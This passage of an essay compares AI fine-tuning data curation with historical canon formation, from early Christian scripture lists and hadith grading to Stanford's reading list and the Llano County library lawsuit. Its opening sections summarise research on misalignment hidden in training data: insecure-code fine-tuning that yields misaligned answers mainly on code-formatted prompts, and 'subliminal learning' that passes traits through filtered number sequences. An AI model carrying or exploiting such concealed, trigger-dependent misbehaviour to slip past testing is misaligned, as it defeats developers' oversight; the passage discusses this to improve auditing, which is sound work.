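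The team then mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code, as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Some misaligned answers remained even at 5% insecure code, which is about the share of safety examples in Olmo 3's demonstrations.

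Fine-tuning models on 10,000 good examples after training them on insecure code didn't solve the problem either. They passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like programming. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational version of the data, which had seemed harmless in 2025, also showed misalignment when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

These datasets are small and artificial, and the good examples did reduce misconduct overall. But a developer who tests only with ordinary questions could easily miss a problem confined to one subject or format. The best way to find it is to test with prompts that resemble the training examples, and outsiders can't write such prompts without knowing what the examples were.

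### Subliminal learning

An expert who read the insecure code could at least see that something was wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues described a harder case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.
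2. They asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discarded any reply containing anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student often said it was the cat, and sometimes answered in character with lines such as "Purrfect!" In discussing the 2025 work, Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student. A person reading the numbers wouldn't detect either trait.

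The signal seems to lie in small statistical differences. A teacher model told to love cats is slightly more likely to choose certain numbers, and a student model that learns to choose them may pick up the preference as a side effect. Nief and colleagues cite a study in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues traced it to LoRA, a common and inexpensive method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original table of numbers, W₀, unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, B and A:

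W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 values, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 values instead of 16.8 million. With so few values to adjust, the student may be unable to imitate the teacher's numbers without also changing something else.

In the team's tests with Qwen2.5 7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Much lower or higher ranks weakened the effect, and it vanished when the team trained all the model's parameters. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

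The effect also depended on testing the model with the same system prompt used in training. A system prompt is a short instruction that assistants usually receive before the user's message, and it may give the model's name, for example. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on a wolf-lover's numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the test used the training prompt, but in only about 13% when the test had no system prompt. When both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

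Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way of passing on behaviour. This conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested but less reassuring in practice, because many developers use LoRA and a company may well use the same system prompt in training and in its product. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same limits apply.

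A reviewer therefore can't certify a corpus just by reading it, even in full. The reviewer also needs to know which model wrote each example and what instructions that model had. This is why the published list of models that wrote the replies for Olmo 3 is useful evidence about safety. The trained model also needs testing, both with the system prompts its users will have and with prompts close to the training data. Reading the examples is still useful because poisonous recipes are easy to spot.

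### Whether anyone could read them all

Fine-tuning examples are few enough for people to read. At a minute per conversation and eight hours a day, one person could read Olmo 3's 110,000 safety demonstrations in about 230 working days. Twenty people could read all 2.15 million demonstrations in about a year. A developer could therefore have someone record a reason for each contested example, which is impossible for web pages.

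Reviewers would still need to look for patterns across examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a reworked version of the Olmo 3 mixture with new safety data. Almost all the short task requests in that data were paired with refusals, so a model might have learned to refuse short requests in general, even if each refusal was correct by itself. The researchers fixed the imbalance by adding short, harmless requests, some of which kept the sensitive wording.

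Most companies publish neither their examples nor their full guidelines, probably for several reasons, some stronger than others. Fine-tuning data has commercial value because competitors can't easily obtain it, whereas they can all crawl the same web. Users' conversations may be private, and WildChat could be released only because its contributors had agreed. A complete set of refused requests might help someone find gaps in a model's safeguards, although Chinese regulators already require companies to keep question sets for testing refusals.

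Companies may also keep fine-tuning examples secret to avoid embarrassment. Hardly anyone objects to a principle of even-handedness, but most readers would find something to dispute in a few hundred approved answers about abortion. Avoiding embarrassment is a poor justification for secrecy. The better reasons justify withholding some of the examples, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the guidelines, the number of examples on each subject and the names of the models that wrote the examples.

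## What criteria did scriptural and imperial canons use, and how were they contested?

When a company keeps its guidelines private, outsiders must infer its standards from the results. Historians have a similar problem with canons, the lists of texts that a community or institution treats as authoritative. The people who drew up these lists explained only some of their choices, and sometimes the reason they gave probably wasn't the real one. As a result, scholars disagree about how Christians chose the New Testament, how Muslims graded reports about Muhammad, and what an 18th-century Chinese emperor wanted from his library.

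### The first Christian lists

In about 140, Marcion, a teacher from the Black Sea coast, drew up the first known fixed list of Christian scripture. He rejected the Jewish scriptures and held that the god they describe was not the father of Jesus. According to *A New Portrait of Marcion* (Moll, 2011), he accepted only the Gospel of Luke and ten letters of Paul, and cut every passage in them that referred favourably to the Old Testament.

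Irenaeus, in *Against Heresies*, accuses Marcion of mutilating Luke and giving his followers "merely a fragment" of the Gospel. According to Litwa, in *Found Christianities*, Marcion believed that "Judaizers" hostile to Paul had inserted passages into his letters, and tried to recover the original text.

Marcion's edition could help settle the matter, but no known manuscript contains it. *Apostle of Marcion* (Bilby and Vinzent, 2025) explains that scholars start reconstructing his version of Paul's letters from quotations by his critics. Many of his distinctive readings also appear in other Greek, Latin and Syriac manuscripts, so some of them may already have been in the copies he used.

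Religion Online's *What the New Testament consists of* argues that other Christians already had authoritative books and that Marcion made them use these more carefully, though some scholars have credited him with inventing the New Testament canon. The Muratorian fragment, 85 lines of poor Latin from a list of accepted books, is an example of that care. Most scholars date the original to the late second century because its author describes a bishop of Rome who died in about 157 as recent, but a minority prefer the fourth century.

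The author often gives reasons, which readers can follow in the translation in Bible Research's *The Muratorian Fragment*:

- The Gospels begin differently, but this doesn't matter because one Spirit declared the main events in all of them.
- Paul wrote to seven churches by name, but in doing so he addressed the whole church, as John did in Revelation.
- Two other letters under Paul's name are forgeries in support of Marcion, and "it is not fitting that gall be mixed with honey".
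- Christians ought to read the *Shepherd*, a book of visions by a Roman named Hermas, but not aloud in church, because he wrote it too recently to count as a prophet or an apostle.

The *Shepherd* thus ranked between scripture and heresy. The author also accepts the Apocalypse of Peter, which describes heaven and hell, but admits that some colleagues won't allow it to be read in church.

### Accepted, disputed and rejected books

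In about 324, *The Church History of Eusebius* sorted Christian books into classes, mainly by how widely churches accepted them. The accepted books included the four Gospels and Paul's letters. Five short letters were disputed, although many people recognised them. Eusebius rejected others, such as the *Shepherd*, but kept them apart from works he considered heretical forgeries, such as the Gospels of Peter and Thomas. He condemned the forgeries because no writer in the church's tradition had thought them worth mentioning, their style was unlike the apostles', and their ideas conflicted with orthodoxy. He put Revelation in both the accepted and rejected classes, each time adding "if it seem proper" or similar words.

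According to the notes to the English edition, Eusebius was recording the churches' usage, not trying to change it. That is mostly fair, but his record wasn't neutral. He dismisses the Apocalypse of Peter on the grounds that no church writer, ancient or contemporary, had drawn on it, yet later in the same work he reports that Clement of Alexandria had written about it.

Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, tried to close the canon in his Easter letter of 367. He named the 27 books of today's New Testament and wrote, "Let no one add to these; let nothing be taken away from them" (translation in Bible Research's *Athanasius on the Canon*). He considered seven other works, including the *Shepherd*, suitable for teaching newcomers. He said heretics had written the books called apocryphal and given them false dates to make them look ancient.

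| Book | Muratorian fragment | Eusebius, about 324 | Athanasius, 367 | Luther, 1522 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Accepted | Accepted or rejected | Canonical | Set apart at the end |
| Hebrews | Not mentioned | Probably accepted, among Paul's letters | Canonical | Set apart at the end |
| James | Not mentioned | Disputed | Canonical | Set apart at the end |
| Jude | Accepted | Disputed | Canonical | Set apart at the end |
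| 2 Peter | Not mentioned | Disputed | Canonical | Among the chief books |
| Apocalypse of Peter | Accepted, with some dissent | Rejected | Not listed | Not included |
| *Shepherd* | For private reading | Rejected | For teaching newcomers | Not included |

A closed list, together with an approved way of interpreting it, also strengthened Athanasius against his rivals. Brakke's *Canon Formation and Social Conflict in Fourth-Century Egypt* (1994) describes study groups around charismatic teachers and communities devoted to venerating martyrs, both of which competed with the bishop's parishes. His *The abundant, never-ending Christian apocrypha, which no list can contain* points out that some Egyptian Christians used "apocrypha" as a term of praise. They applied it to books under the names of figures such as Moses and Enoch, which they believed had been lost and found again or reserved for a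 special group. Athanasius denied that any such books existed, so he didn't have to argue about each one.

Many rejected books vanished, probably because too few people kept copying them. The Teaching of the Apostles, which Athanasius also recommended for newcomers, was lost until a Greek bishop found a copy in Constantinople in 1873. The only complete copy of the Gospel of Thomas was found in Egypt in 1945, among the books of the Nag Hammadi library. In the popular account, someone had hidden these books from an increasingly oppressive church, but Lewis and Blount (2014) ask whether the famous story of their discovery is fiction.

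### Whether the criteria came first

Historians usually reduce the early writers' reasons to three criteria: a book had to come from an apostle or an apostle's follower, agree with received teaching, and be in wide use among the churches. But De Jonge (2003), in *The Canons of the New Testament*, cites a study that found at least 11 criteria, including age, clarity and whether a book was edifying.

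Early Christians applied these criteria with what de Jonge calls "irritating inconsistency". They rejected the Gospel of Thomas even though it carried an apostle's name. They also left out the letter 1 Clement, which is probably older than 2 Peter and Jude, but included those two. Hebrews was accepted although nobody knew who had written it. De Jonge argues that this happened because writers often used the criteria to justify the respect or disapproval that a book already had.

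De Jonge also suspects that the real test was often orthodoxy, even when writers gave reasons that sounded more objective. *The New Testament Canon*, an earlier version of his essay, gives the example of Gaius, a Roman priest who rejected the Gospel of John in about 210. Gaius said it contradicted the other Gospels, but he also fiercely opposed the Montanists, a prophetic movement that relied on it. The fourth-century scholar Didymus called 2 Peter a forgery, but de Jonge thinks he really objected to its prediction that the world would end suddenly in fire.

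This is plausible, but hidden motives are hard to prove, and a convenient reason can still be correct. Most modern scholars agree with Didymus that Peter didn't write 2 Peter. Orthodoxy also wasn't always enough for inclusion. The Muratorian fragment treats the *Shepherd* as sound enough to recommend but excludes it because of its date.

Some Christian writers reject the idea that the church chose its scriptures by applying criteria. Kruger (2018), in *Why I Don't Prefer the Phrase "Criteria of Canonicity"*, objects that the term suggests a judge applying an external standard to the books. Christianity Today describes the criteria as after-the-fact explanations, because the church had its theology before it had a canon and the books already carried authority. But by the second century, Christians knew much of that theology from the same books, so judging a text by its agreement with those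 books favoured what they already read.

### Whether councils decided or ratified

The Council of Nicaea did not choose the New Testament in 325, though many people believe it did. Kruger, in *Ten basic facts about the NT canon that every Christian should memorize*, says that no council did, and that the regional councils at Laodicea, Hippo and Carthage affirmed books instead of picking the ones they liked. On this view, the councils ratified existing church practice.

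De Jonge gives later decisions a larger role. He considers the lists drawn up between 367 and 419 provisional, since later lists vary almost as much as earlier ones. A list in a sixth-century manuscript of Paul's letters includes the *Shepherd* and the Apocalypse of Peter but omits Hebrews and Philippians, although the list may be older than the manuscript. In his view, the first really effective measures were the Catholic Council of Trent's ruling on the canon in 1546 and the Protestant confessions of faith a few years later.

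The ratifying view fits the four Gospels and most of Paul's letters, which churches were using long before any council met, but it fits the disputed books less well. The list attributed to Laodicea leaves out Revelation, while the one from Carthage a few decades later includes it, so at least one of these councils must have done more than record a general agreement.

### Luther's four books

Martin Luther reopened the question in 1522, when he moved Hebrews, James, Jude and Revelation to the end of his German New Testament. In his prefaces, which Bible Research reprints in English, he called a book apostolic if it taught Christ, whoever wrote it. Even a book by Judas or Pilate could meet this test, and one by Peter could fail it.

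James failed Luther's test because it says that works justify a person, which he took to contradict Paul, and because it never mentions Christ's suffering or resurrection. Luther also argued about authorship, but doctrine seems to have mattered more to him. If he had been following the ancient doubts, he would also have moved 2 Peter, which the early church doubted more than any other book. Of Revelation he wrote, "My spirit cannot accommodate itself to this book."

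Luther printed all four books and left readers free to think better of them than he did. He later softened the preface to James and replaced the one to Revelation. Lutheran churches today accept the four as canonical, though some of their theologians still rank the books disputed in antiquity slightly below the others. Demoting the books openly and giving reasons proved much easier to reverse than omitting them would have been.

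### Grading reports by who passed them on

Muslim scholars went further and graded texts. A hadith is a report of something Muhammad said, did or allowed, and Muslims use hadith alongside the Quran as a source of law. By the ninth century, a huge number were circulating, many of them forged. Scholars responded by investigating the people who had passed on each report. A hadith therefore consists of a text and an isnad, the list of names of those who passed it on.

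The most respected Sunni collection, by al-Bukhari (died 870), opens with a report that the value of actions depends on intentions. Al-Bukhari heard it from al-Humaydi, who heard it from Sufyan, who heard it from Yahya ibn Sa'id. Three more people, ending with the caliph Umar, connect Yahya to Muhammad.

In the 13th century, Ibn al-Salah set out what became the standard conditions for a sound report:

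1. The chain has no gaps.
2. Every transmitter was of upright character.
3. Every transmitter was accurate.
4. The report doesn't conflict with more reliable ones.
5. It has no hidden defect, such as a name that somebody added by mistake.

Scholars rated a report fair if a transmitter was slightly less accurate, weak if the report fell further short, and forged if somebody had made it up. Several weak chains could together raise a report to fair if the weakness came from poor memory and not dishonesty. The scholars didn't calculate the odds, but arithmetic supports their caution. If six people each pass a report on correctly 95% of the time, the whole chain does so only about 74% of the time, so a second independent chain adds considerable support.

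A report's grade determined how people could use it. Lawyers needed sound or fair reports, but many scholars allowed weak ones for encouraging good deeds. Forgeries had their own collections. Ibn al-Jawzi (died 1201) compiled a famous one that gave his reasons for condemning each report, and later scholars used it to argue that he had condemned too many.

Individual critics, rather than a central office, awarded the grades, using biographical dictionaries of transmitters. Ibn Hajar (died 1449) sorted transmitters into 12 ranks, from Muhammad's companions down to liars. Critics could sometimes judge a transmitter's honesty separately from doctrine. For example, Bukhari included a report from Imran ibn Hittan, who belonged to a sect that Sunnis considered heretical.

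Sunni hadith scholars exempted Muhammad's companions from scrutiny, treating them all as upright. Shia scholars did not, and they compiled their own collections with chains of transmission that run largely through their imams. The Sunni collections of Bukhari and his pupil Muslim became harder to question over time. In the tenth century, al-Daraqutni criticised about 200 reports in the two collections. In the 20th century, other scholars attacked al-Albani for calling some of Muslim's reports weak.

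### Whether the chains are genuine

Muslim critics knew that people forged chains of transmission as well as texts, but modern historians disagree about how many forgeries they caught. In 1890, the Hungarian scholar Ignaz Goldziher argued that many reports in respected collections reflect disputes that began after Muhammad's death. Joseph Schacht went further in 1950. He found legal opinions that early texts attribute to jurists who lived after Muhammad, and that later texts attribute to Muhammad himself. He concluded that people had extended the chains backwards over time, in which case a perfect chain might be a sign of late invention.

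Schacht relied partly on silence, assuming that a report didn't yet exist if a jurist didn't cite it in an argument it would have helped. The Indian scholar M. M. Azami replied that jurists had many reasons for leaving reports out, and that Muslims had been writing hadith down from early on.

Later scholars focused on the common link, the earliest person from whom a report's chains branch. For the report about intentions, this is Yahya ibn Sa'id, who died in about 760. Only one line of names precedes him, but many people claimed to have heard the report from him. G. H. A. Juynboll generally took a common link to be the likely originator of the wording. The German historian Harald Motzki thought the common link might instead be the first person to teach an older report to many students.

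Motzki tested chains of transmitters by comparing them with the wording of the reports. If one teacher's students share phrases that another teacher's students don't, the chains probably record real teaching. A forger who copied a text and attached new names would tend to leave wording that didn't match them. Scholars can use this method to trace some reports to within a century of Muhammad's death in 632, which makes Schacht's general scepticism look excessive. They can rarely trace a report to Muhammad, so the earliest names, which matter most to believers, remain the hardest to check. Some Muslim reformers, such as Sayyid Ahmad Khan in 19th-century India, have also doubted the chains and wanted to judge reports more by their content.

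### The Siku Quanshu and its catalogue

Unlike the hadith critics, the editors of the *Siku Quanshu* ("Complete Books of the Four Repositories") worked for a single ruler, the Qianlong Emperor of China's Qing dynasty, who ordered the library in 1772. At first, few owners sent in their books, because the government punished people for writings against the dynasty. The emperor then promised to return the books and not to punish owners whose books contained such writings. Within three months, four to five thousand books had arrived.

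More than 361 scholars reviewed the books, and about 3,800 scribes copied the chosen ones by hand in return for government posts. The library took ten years and was complete in 1782. It contained about 3,500 works in more than 36,000 volumes, grouped into classics, histories, philosophy and science, and literature. The emperor had seven sets made, four for his own palaces and three for libraries in the south.

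The editors also wrote a catalogue that describes these works and some 6,800 others they had left out. Each entry covers the author, the main argument and the editors' opinion of the work. Few selectors have left so full an account of what they rejected. Readers can compare the entries for accepted and rejected works on the same subject to see how the editors distinguished them.

Some of the criteria were scholarly. The editors checked local histories against central government records, and when they couldn't verify a document, they often listed only its title. This method was careful, but it favoured the government's version of events. Other criteria concerned doctrine or taste. The editors copied the Jesuit Matteo Ricci's translation of Euclid but only described his book introducing Christianity, and they explained in one notice that the dynasty used Europeans' technical skills but forbade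 the spread of their teachings. They left out popular novels and plays almost entirely.

### What the bans destroyed

The same search for books produced a list of more than 2,800 banned works. Most were from the last decades of the Ming, the dynasty the Qing had overthrown, and contained hostile remarks about the Qing or their Manchu people. Officials burned copies along with the wooden blocks used to print them. The editors cut or altered another 400 to 500 works.

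Punishment made the search harsher because officials could see that it was safer to report too many books than too few. In 1777, the emperor had Wang Xihou executed for a dictionary that printed emperors' personal names in full, and removed the provincial governor who had suggested a milder penalty.

The catalogue is little help with these bans because most of the banned works have no notice in it. The 6,800 works that it describes but the editors did not copy were mostly ones they considered inferior or unnecessary, and people could still own them. The selection is therefore very well documented where the editors were judging quality, but much less so where the emperor was suppressing opposition.

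Historians disagree about whether the emperor planned the censorship from the start. Some think he used the library to draw dangerous books into the open. R. Kent Guy's *The Emperor's Four Treasuries* (1987) instead describes a scholarly project in which the censorship grew over time, as officials and scholars pursued their own interests alongside the emperor's. The emperor's promise not to punish owners fits either account.

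The extent of the loss is also in dispute. Accounts that stress the burning treat the project as a cultural disaster, but some historians argue that most of the banned works survive and that most of the books China has lost were never banned. Owners hid some copies, and others survived abroad. A series that a Beijing publisher began in the 1990s reprints more than 600 of the banned works, so at least that many survive, but this doesn't show that most did. Imperial approval didn't guarantee survival either, since wars in the 19th century destroyed three of the seven sets of the approved collection and most of a fourth.

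Alterations can be harder to notice than bans, because the altered copy looks complete. A famous poem attributed to the general Yue Fei refers to eating the flesh of barbarians, a word that could offend the Manchus. The *Siku Quanshu* version still refers to eating flesh but no longer mentions barbarians, a change that only a reader with an older copy would notice.

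## What did the literary canon disputes and library policies settle?

The American professors who fought over the literary canon in the 1980s and 1990s decided what students had to read, so they had to argue about why one book deserved a place more than another. Unlike the Qianlong Emperor, they couldn't burn the books they rejected, and students could still find those books in a library. Public librarians had already been writing down their reasons for choosing books for decades, along with rules about who applied them.

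### Merit, purpose and schooling

The critic Harold Bloom made the best-known case for a canon of merit in *The Western Canon* (1994), which discusses 26 writers. He thought great works had an originality so strange that readers never quite got used to it, and that later writers kept these works alive by competing with them. His test was whether a work demanded rereading. He denied that reading such works made anyone a better citizen, so he rejected the moral arguments of other traditionalists. Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, recount that he dismissed feminist and postcolonial critics as "resenters" who were adapting the canon to their politics.

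*Great Books of the Western World*, a set that Encyclopaedia Britannica first published in 1952, tried to judge merit by rules. Its editors wanted books that mattered to present-day readers, rewarded repeated reading and contributed to at least 25 of the 102 "great ideas" in the set's index. A program could almost apply the third test. But the editors' staff had compiled the index from the books in the set, so the test favoured books that discussed the same ideas, and the first edition included no books by women.

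The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith rejected the idea of merit that both projects relied on. In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), she argued that a work has value for people with particular needs and interests, and that its value changes when these do. She thought Homer's survival was consistent with this, because once people value a work, they copy, teach and quote it, and the next generation judges books by standards that the work helped to form.

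She held that some judgements are more useful than others for a given purpose, although critics called her view relativism. On her account, a developer who calls a web page "high-quality" has to say what the page is good for, as Google's C4 team did when it named the tasks it had in mind.

John Guillory thought both sides in the canon dispute were wrong to focus on which books were taught. Paiella (2018), in *The Canon*, summarises his argument in *Cultural Capital* (1993), named after the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for knowledge and tastes that bring social advantage. Students read a syllabus, not the whole canon, and the school that sets it also determines who learns to read difficult texts and write in an educated style. Changing the titles doesn't change who gets into the classroom, and a student at an elite university can gain much the same advantage from studying Toni Morrison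 as from studying Milton.

### Stanford's reading list

From 1980, all first-year students at Stanford University took a course called Western Culture. They chose among several tracks, which all had to include the same 15 works, among them Plato's *Republic* and Dante's *Inferno*. Lindenberger, a professor who had helped create one of the tracks, recounts the dispute over the course in *On the Sacrality of Reading Lists* (1990). The people who chose the list told him that they had only wanted students to have some reading in common, and that many other books would have done just as well.

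In spring 1986, the Black Student Union called the course racist and pointed out that the list contained no black writers. Groups representing Hispanic students and feminists soon added complaints. That year a Stanford dean, Carolyn Lougee, told the faculty senate that such courses were not "a timeless, eternal distillate of human wisdom", in a speech that Education Week's *Inventing a 'New Model' For Shared-Culture Study* (1988) reprinted. The history supports her, because Stanford borrowed the idea from a 1919 course at Columbia University, which grew out of wartime classes that taught American recruits about the European heritage they were about to defend.

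A Stanford task force spent a year and a half on the question before the faculty senate took it up. Students demonstrated and William Bennett, the US education secretary, campaigned against the change, but the senate had the final say. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stanford's core 'canon' debate ends in compromise* reports that the senate voted 23 to 20 to keep some form of core list, and that members once argued for 35 minutes over whether the word "America" implied nationalism. In spring 1988 the senate agreed on a replacement course, Cultures, Ideas, and Values (CIV).

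| | Western Culture | CIV |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reading | 15 fixed works | A short list that the teaching staff chose each year |
| Works by women and minorities | Up to each track | Compulsory in every track |
| Non-European cultures | Up to each track | At least one in every track |
| Race, gender and class | Up to each track | A major theme of at least one text each term |

The first year's list named the Bible, Plato, Augustine, Machiavelli, Rousseau and Marx. Accounts of the change differ because some count this as a core list and others don't. The Monitor reported that Stanford had cut its core list from 15 to six, while The Stanford Daily's *The IHUM epic* (2012) says the university dropped it.

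Bennett called the decision a capitulation to "pressure politics and intimidation", according to Education Week's *On Study of the West at Stanford* (1988), and argued that students should study the West first of all because it was theirs. A local newspaper announced that Stanford had ended Western civilization. Bill King, the president of the Black Student Union, expected the new course to acknowledge that the West had international origins. Mary Dillard, a third-year student, told the Monitor that adding a few authors wouldn't end what she called cultural arrogance.

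Dillard's modest expectations proved the most accurate. The Los Angeles Times (1990) describes CIV as seven of the standard courses with some works added, plus one unorthodox new course, "Europe and the Americas". For the second year, the staff named only the Bible, Marx and Freud, and otherwise listed categories such as "a Renaissance dramatist". Lindenberger remarks that everyone assumed the dramatist would be Shakespeare.

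Stanford's CIV programme lasted about a decade and ended for more mundane reasons than people had predicted. A 1994 review found that its tracks differed too much in content, workload and grading, and professors complained of having too many books to cover. In 2012, a one-term course on themes replaced CIV's successor, with energy and evil among the proposed topics. One instructor complained that the university had given in to students' demand for choice. Meanwhile, a voluntary great-books programme that began in 1974 kept most of its reading list and remained highly rated.

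Guillory had argued that the humanities declined because they had lost value as cultural capital, not because of new books. Stanford's experience fits that explanation and counts against the belief, shared by both sides in 1988, that a great deal depended on the reading list, though Stanford is only one university.

### Whether texts can represent groups

If a syllabus must include authors from particular groups, somebody has to decide which groups and how many authors. Minority students were nearly 40% of Stanford's undergraduates, and Lindenberger asked whether each minority would get texts in proportion to its numbers. If so, the Hindu scriptures would get little room, because Stanford had few Indian students. Chinese American students might prefer Tang dynasty poetry or Maxine Hong Kingston's writing about Chinese American life. The official minority statistics didn't count Jewish students.

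Guillory's objection is more fundamental than these practical problems. People on an electoral roll can choose a representative and later vote that person out, but nobody elects an author, and an author may disagree with most of the group he or she supposedly represents. If a developer doubled the amount of Welsh in a corpus, Welsh speakers would still have no say over the model and might not be able to afford it. A developer could also meet a group's quota with text its members didn't write, such as the imitations of African American English in C4.

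Defenders of representation can reply that their case never depended on authors being delegates. King told the senate that the existing course hurt people "mentally and emotionally", which could be true whether or not any author spoke for them. Defenders can also argue that a broader syllabus is more accurate. Judith Brown, a history professor, told the Monitor that teaching only European works didn't make sense intellectually, and the track on science and technology had always included Chinese and Arab contributions because its subject couldn't be explained without them. Broadening the syllabus also doesn't prevent anyone from widening access to education.

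The argument from accuracy is the strongest of these for a corpus, because a model can't learn a dialect or a body of knowledge that is missing from its training text. But this argument supports including enough text for the model to learn from, which may be far more or far less than a group's share of the population would suggest.

### How libraries write their rules down

A public library also has limited space, but its staff usually choose books under a written policy that the library's board has approved. The American Library Association (ALA) publishes guidance on writing these policies. It recommends listing the selection criteria, such as accuracy, reviews, local demand and a range of viewpoints, and stating who is responsible for choosing books and how staff withdraw old ones.

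The guidance gives particular attention to readers who object to a book. The ALA defines a challenge as an attempt to remove or restrict material because of somebody's objections, according to the State Library of Oregon's *Oregon Intellectual Freedom Clearinghouse 2026 Report* (2026), so merely disliking a book aloud doesn't count. The recommended procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A member of staff discusses the complaint with the reader and explains the policy.
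2. A reader who is still unhappy fills in a form, which asks whether he or she has read the whole work.
3. A committee reads the work and judges it against the policy, while the book stays on the shelf.
4. The reader receives a written decision and can appeal to the board.

Llano County, Texas, which has about 21,000 people and three library branches, had many of the usual rules for choosing and removing books. Under state law, the county librarian "shall determine which books" to buy, supervised by the commissioners court, the county's elected governing body. The library's policy states that stocking a book doesn't endorse its viewpoint. To remove books, which librarians call weeding, the county used a method from a Texas State Library manual known by the acronym MUSTIE. A book could be weeded if it was misleading, ugly (meaning damaged), superseded, trivial, irrelevant to local readers,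 or available elsewhere. Only the library director and the branches' head librarians could weed, and they usually did so in August.

Staff can check records for damage, loans and other branches' holdings. But someone has to judge whether a book is misleading or trivial, so the policy also depends on who that is.

### What happened in Llano County

In 2021, some Llano residents complained about children's picture books on flatulence, which the library director had ordered partly because they had good reviews. The head of the commissioners court and one of its members told her to remove them, and she did. In November, a resident sent the head of the court a list of other books in the library and called them "pornographic filth". She had taken the titles from a 16-page list by a state legislator.

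Staff pulled the listed books, and within a week the director had removed eight she hadn't read. They included *Caste*, Isabel Wilkerson's book about American racism, and a history of the Ku Klux Klan for young readers. The director later fired a librarian who had refused to take part. The commissioners also replaced the library's advisory board with one that included several of the campaigners, and the new board closed its meetings to the public.

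Seven library users sued over the removal of 17 books. The library director testified that she had removed them under the ordinary weeding rules. She said that Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, which has drawings of a naked toddler, was worn and little used, but admitted that people borrowed it regularly and that the library had no record of damage. The head librarian testified, after reviewing each book, that removing 11 of them had broken the county's guidelines. The county's lawyers didn't cross-examine her. In March 2023, a federal judge found that the weeding explanation was probably a pretext and ordered all 17 books back.

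The written rules and lending records let outsiders test the official reason for each removal. Historians of the New Testament canon have no such records to check a bishop's reasons against, and they can't question him under oath.

### What the judges decided

In May 2025, the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the order by ten votes to seven. The majority in *Little v. Llano County* (2025) held that the constitutional right to receive information doesn't let readers challenge a library's choice of books. The judges reasoned that people can buy a removed book or borrow it elsewhere, and that courts have no workable way to separate forbidden removals from permitted ones. Two judges on an earlier panel had used the same legal test and still disagreed about nine of the 17 books. The majority also argued that a library must be free to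 discard books that promote racism or Holocaust denial, even though these are viewpoints too.

Seven of the ten went further and concluded that a library's choice of books is government speech, which the free-speech clause doesn't restrict. In their view, a county conveys a message by choosing books, just as a museum does by choosing portraits. The message is that the books are worth reading, not that the county agrees with all of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seven Fifth Circuit Judges on Public Library Selection and Curation Decisions* (2025) explains that this part isn't binding precedent, because seven judges out of 17 are not a majority.

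The seven judges also cited librarians' own manuals to rebut the claim by the ALA and its allies that weeding wasn't a way to remove controversial material. The Texas manual recommends weeding books with "outdated philosophies on ethics and moral values", and an ALA handbook recommends removing items with stereotypes or "outdated thinking". The judges were right on this point, because such rules aren't neutral maintenance, though librarians may have good reasons for them.

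Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the seven dissenters, replied that the case was about why officials had removed these books. He relied on *Pico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about school libraries, in which several justices agreed that officials may not remove books merely to suppress ideas they dislike. The Fifth Circuit had applied that principle in a 1995 case about a Louisiana school board that removed a book about voodoo after ignoring the recommendation of two review committees. The judges treated the board's disregard of its own procedure as a sign of an improper motive. The 2025 majority overruled the 1995 decision.

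Higginson saw no practical difference between the majority's ruling and the government-speech theory that only seven judges had endorsed. Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Reverses Ruling in Texas Book Banning Case* (2025) reports, citing the dissent, that the county's lawyer had conceded that nothing would stop officials from removing every book about women's suffrage or the benefits of owning guns.

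Courts examine motives in many other kinds of case, and the evidence in this one was unusually full, though the majority had a fair point that motives can be hard to separate from judgements about a book. One concurring judge also asked why a library should be free to refuse a book but not to remove it, and the dissent's answer isn't entirely satisfying. The seven judges who adopted the government-speech theory noted that people can still vote against officials they disagree with, but that does little for readers whose neighbours mostly support the removals.

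The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County* (2025). A refusal doesn't endorse the ruling, which binds courts only in the three states. In *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025), the American Library Association predicts that the ruling will significantly restrict the freedom to read there. The federal appeals court for Iowa and several neighbouring states had decided in 2024 that removing school library books is not government speech. School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County* notes that even Llano County's lawyer had urged the Supreme Court to wait for more appeals courts to rule.

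*The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now* (Jensen, 2025) reports that Florida relied heavily on the ruling that December to defend a state law on school library books. Llano's rules had named a responsible person and stated the grounds for withdrawing books, but the director worked for the commissioners. Readers in the three states can no longer use the free-speech clause to hold such officials to the rules.

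### Which authors language models name

Language models now recommend books too, without a board or written policy for doing so. Toro Isaza and Kopp asked four models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to name between 5 and 100 books. Some prompts asked for books or fiction, and others for classics or works from the "literary canon", "Western literary canon" or "global literary canon". The models gave 30,302 answers but only 2,238 different titles. Half the titles came up no more than twice, while *Pride and Prejudice* came up 652 times and was every model's most frequent choice.

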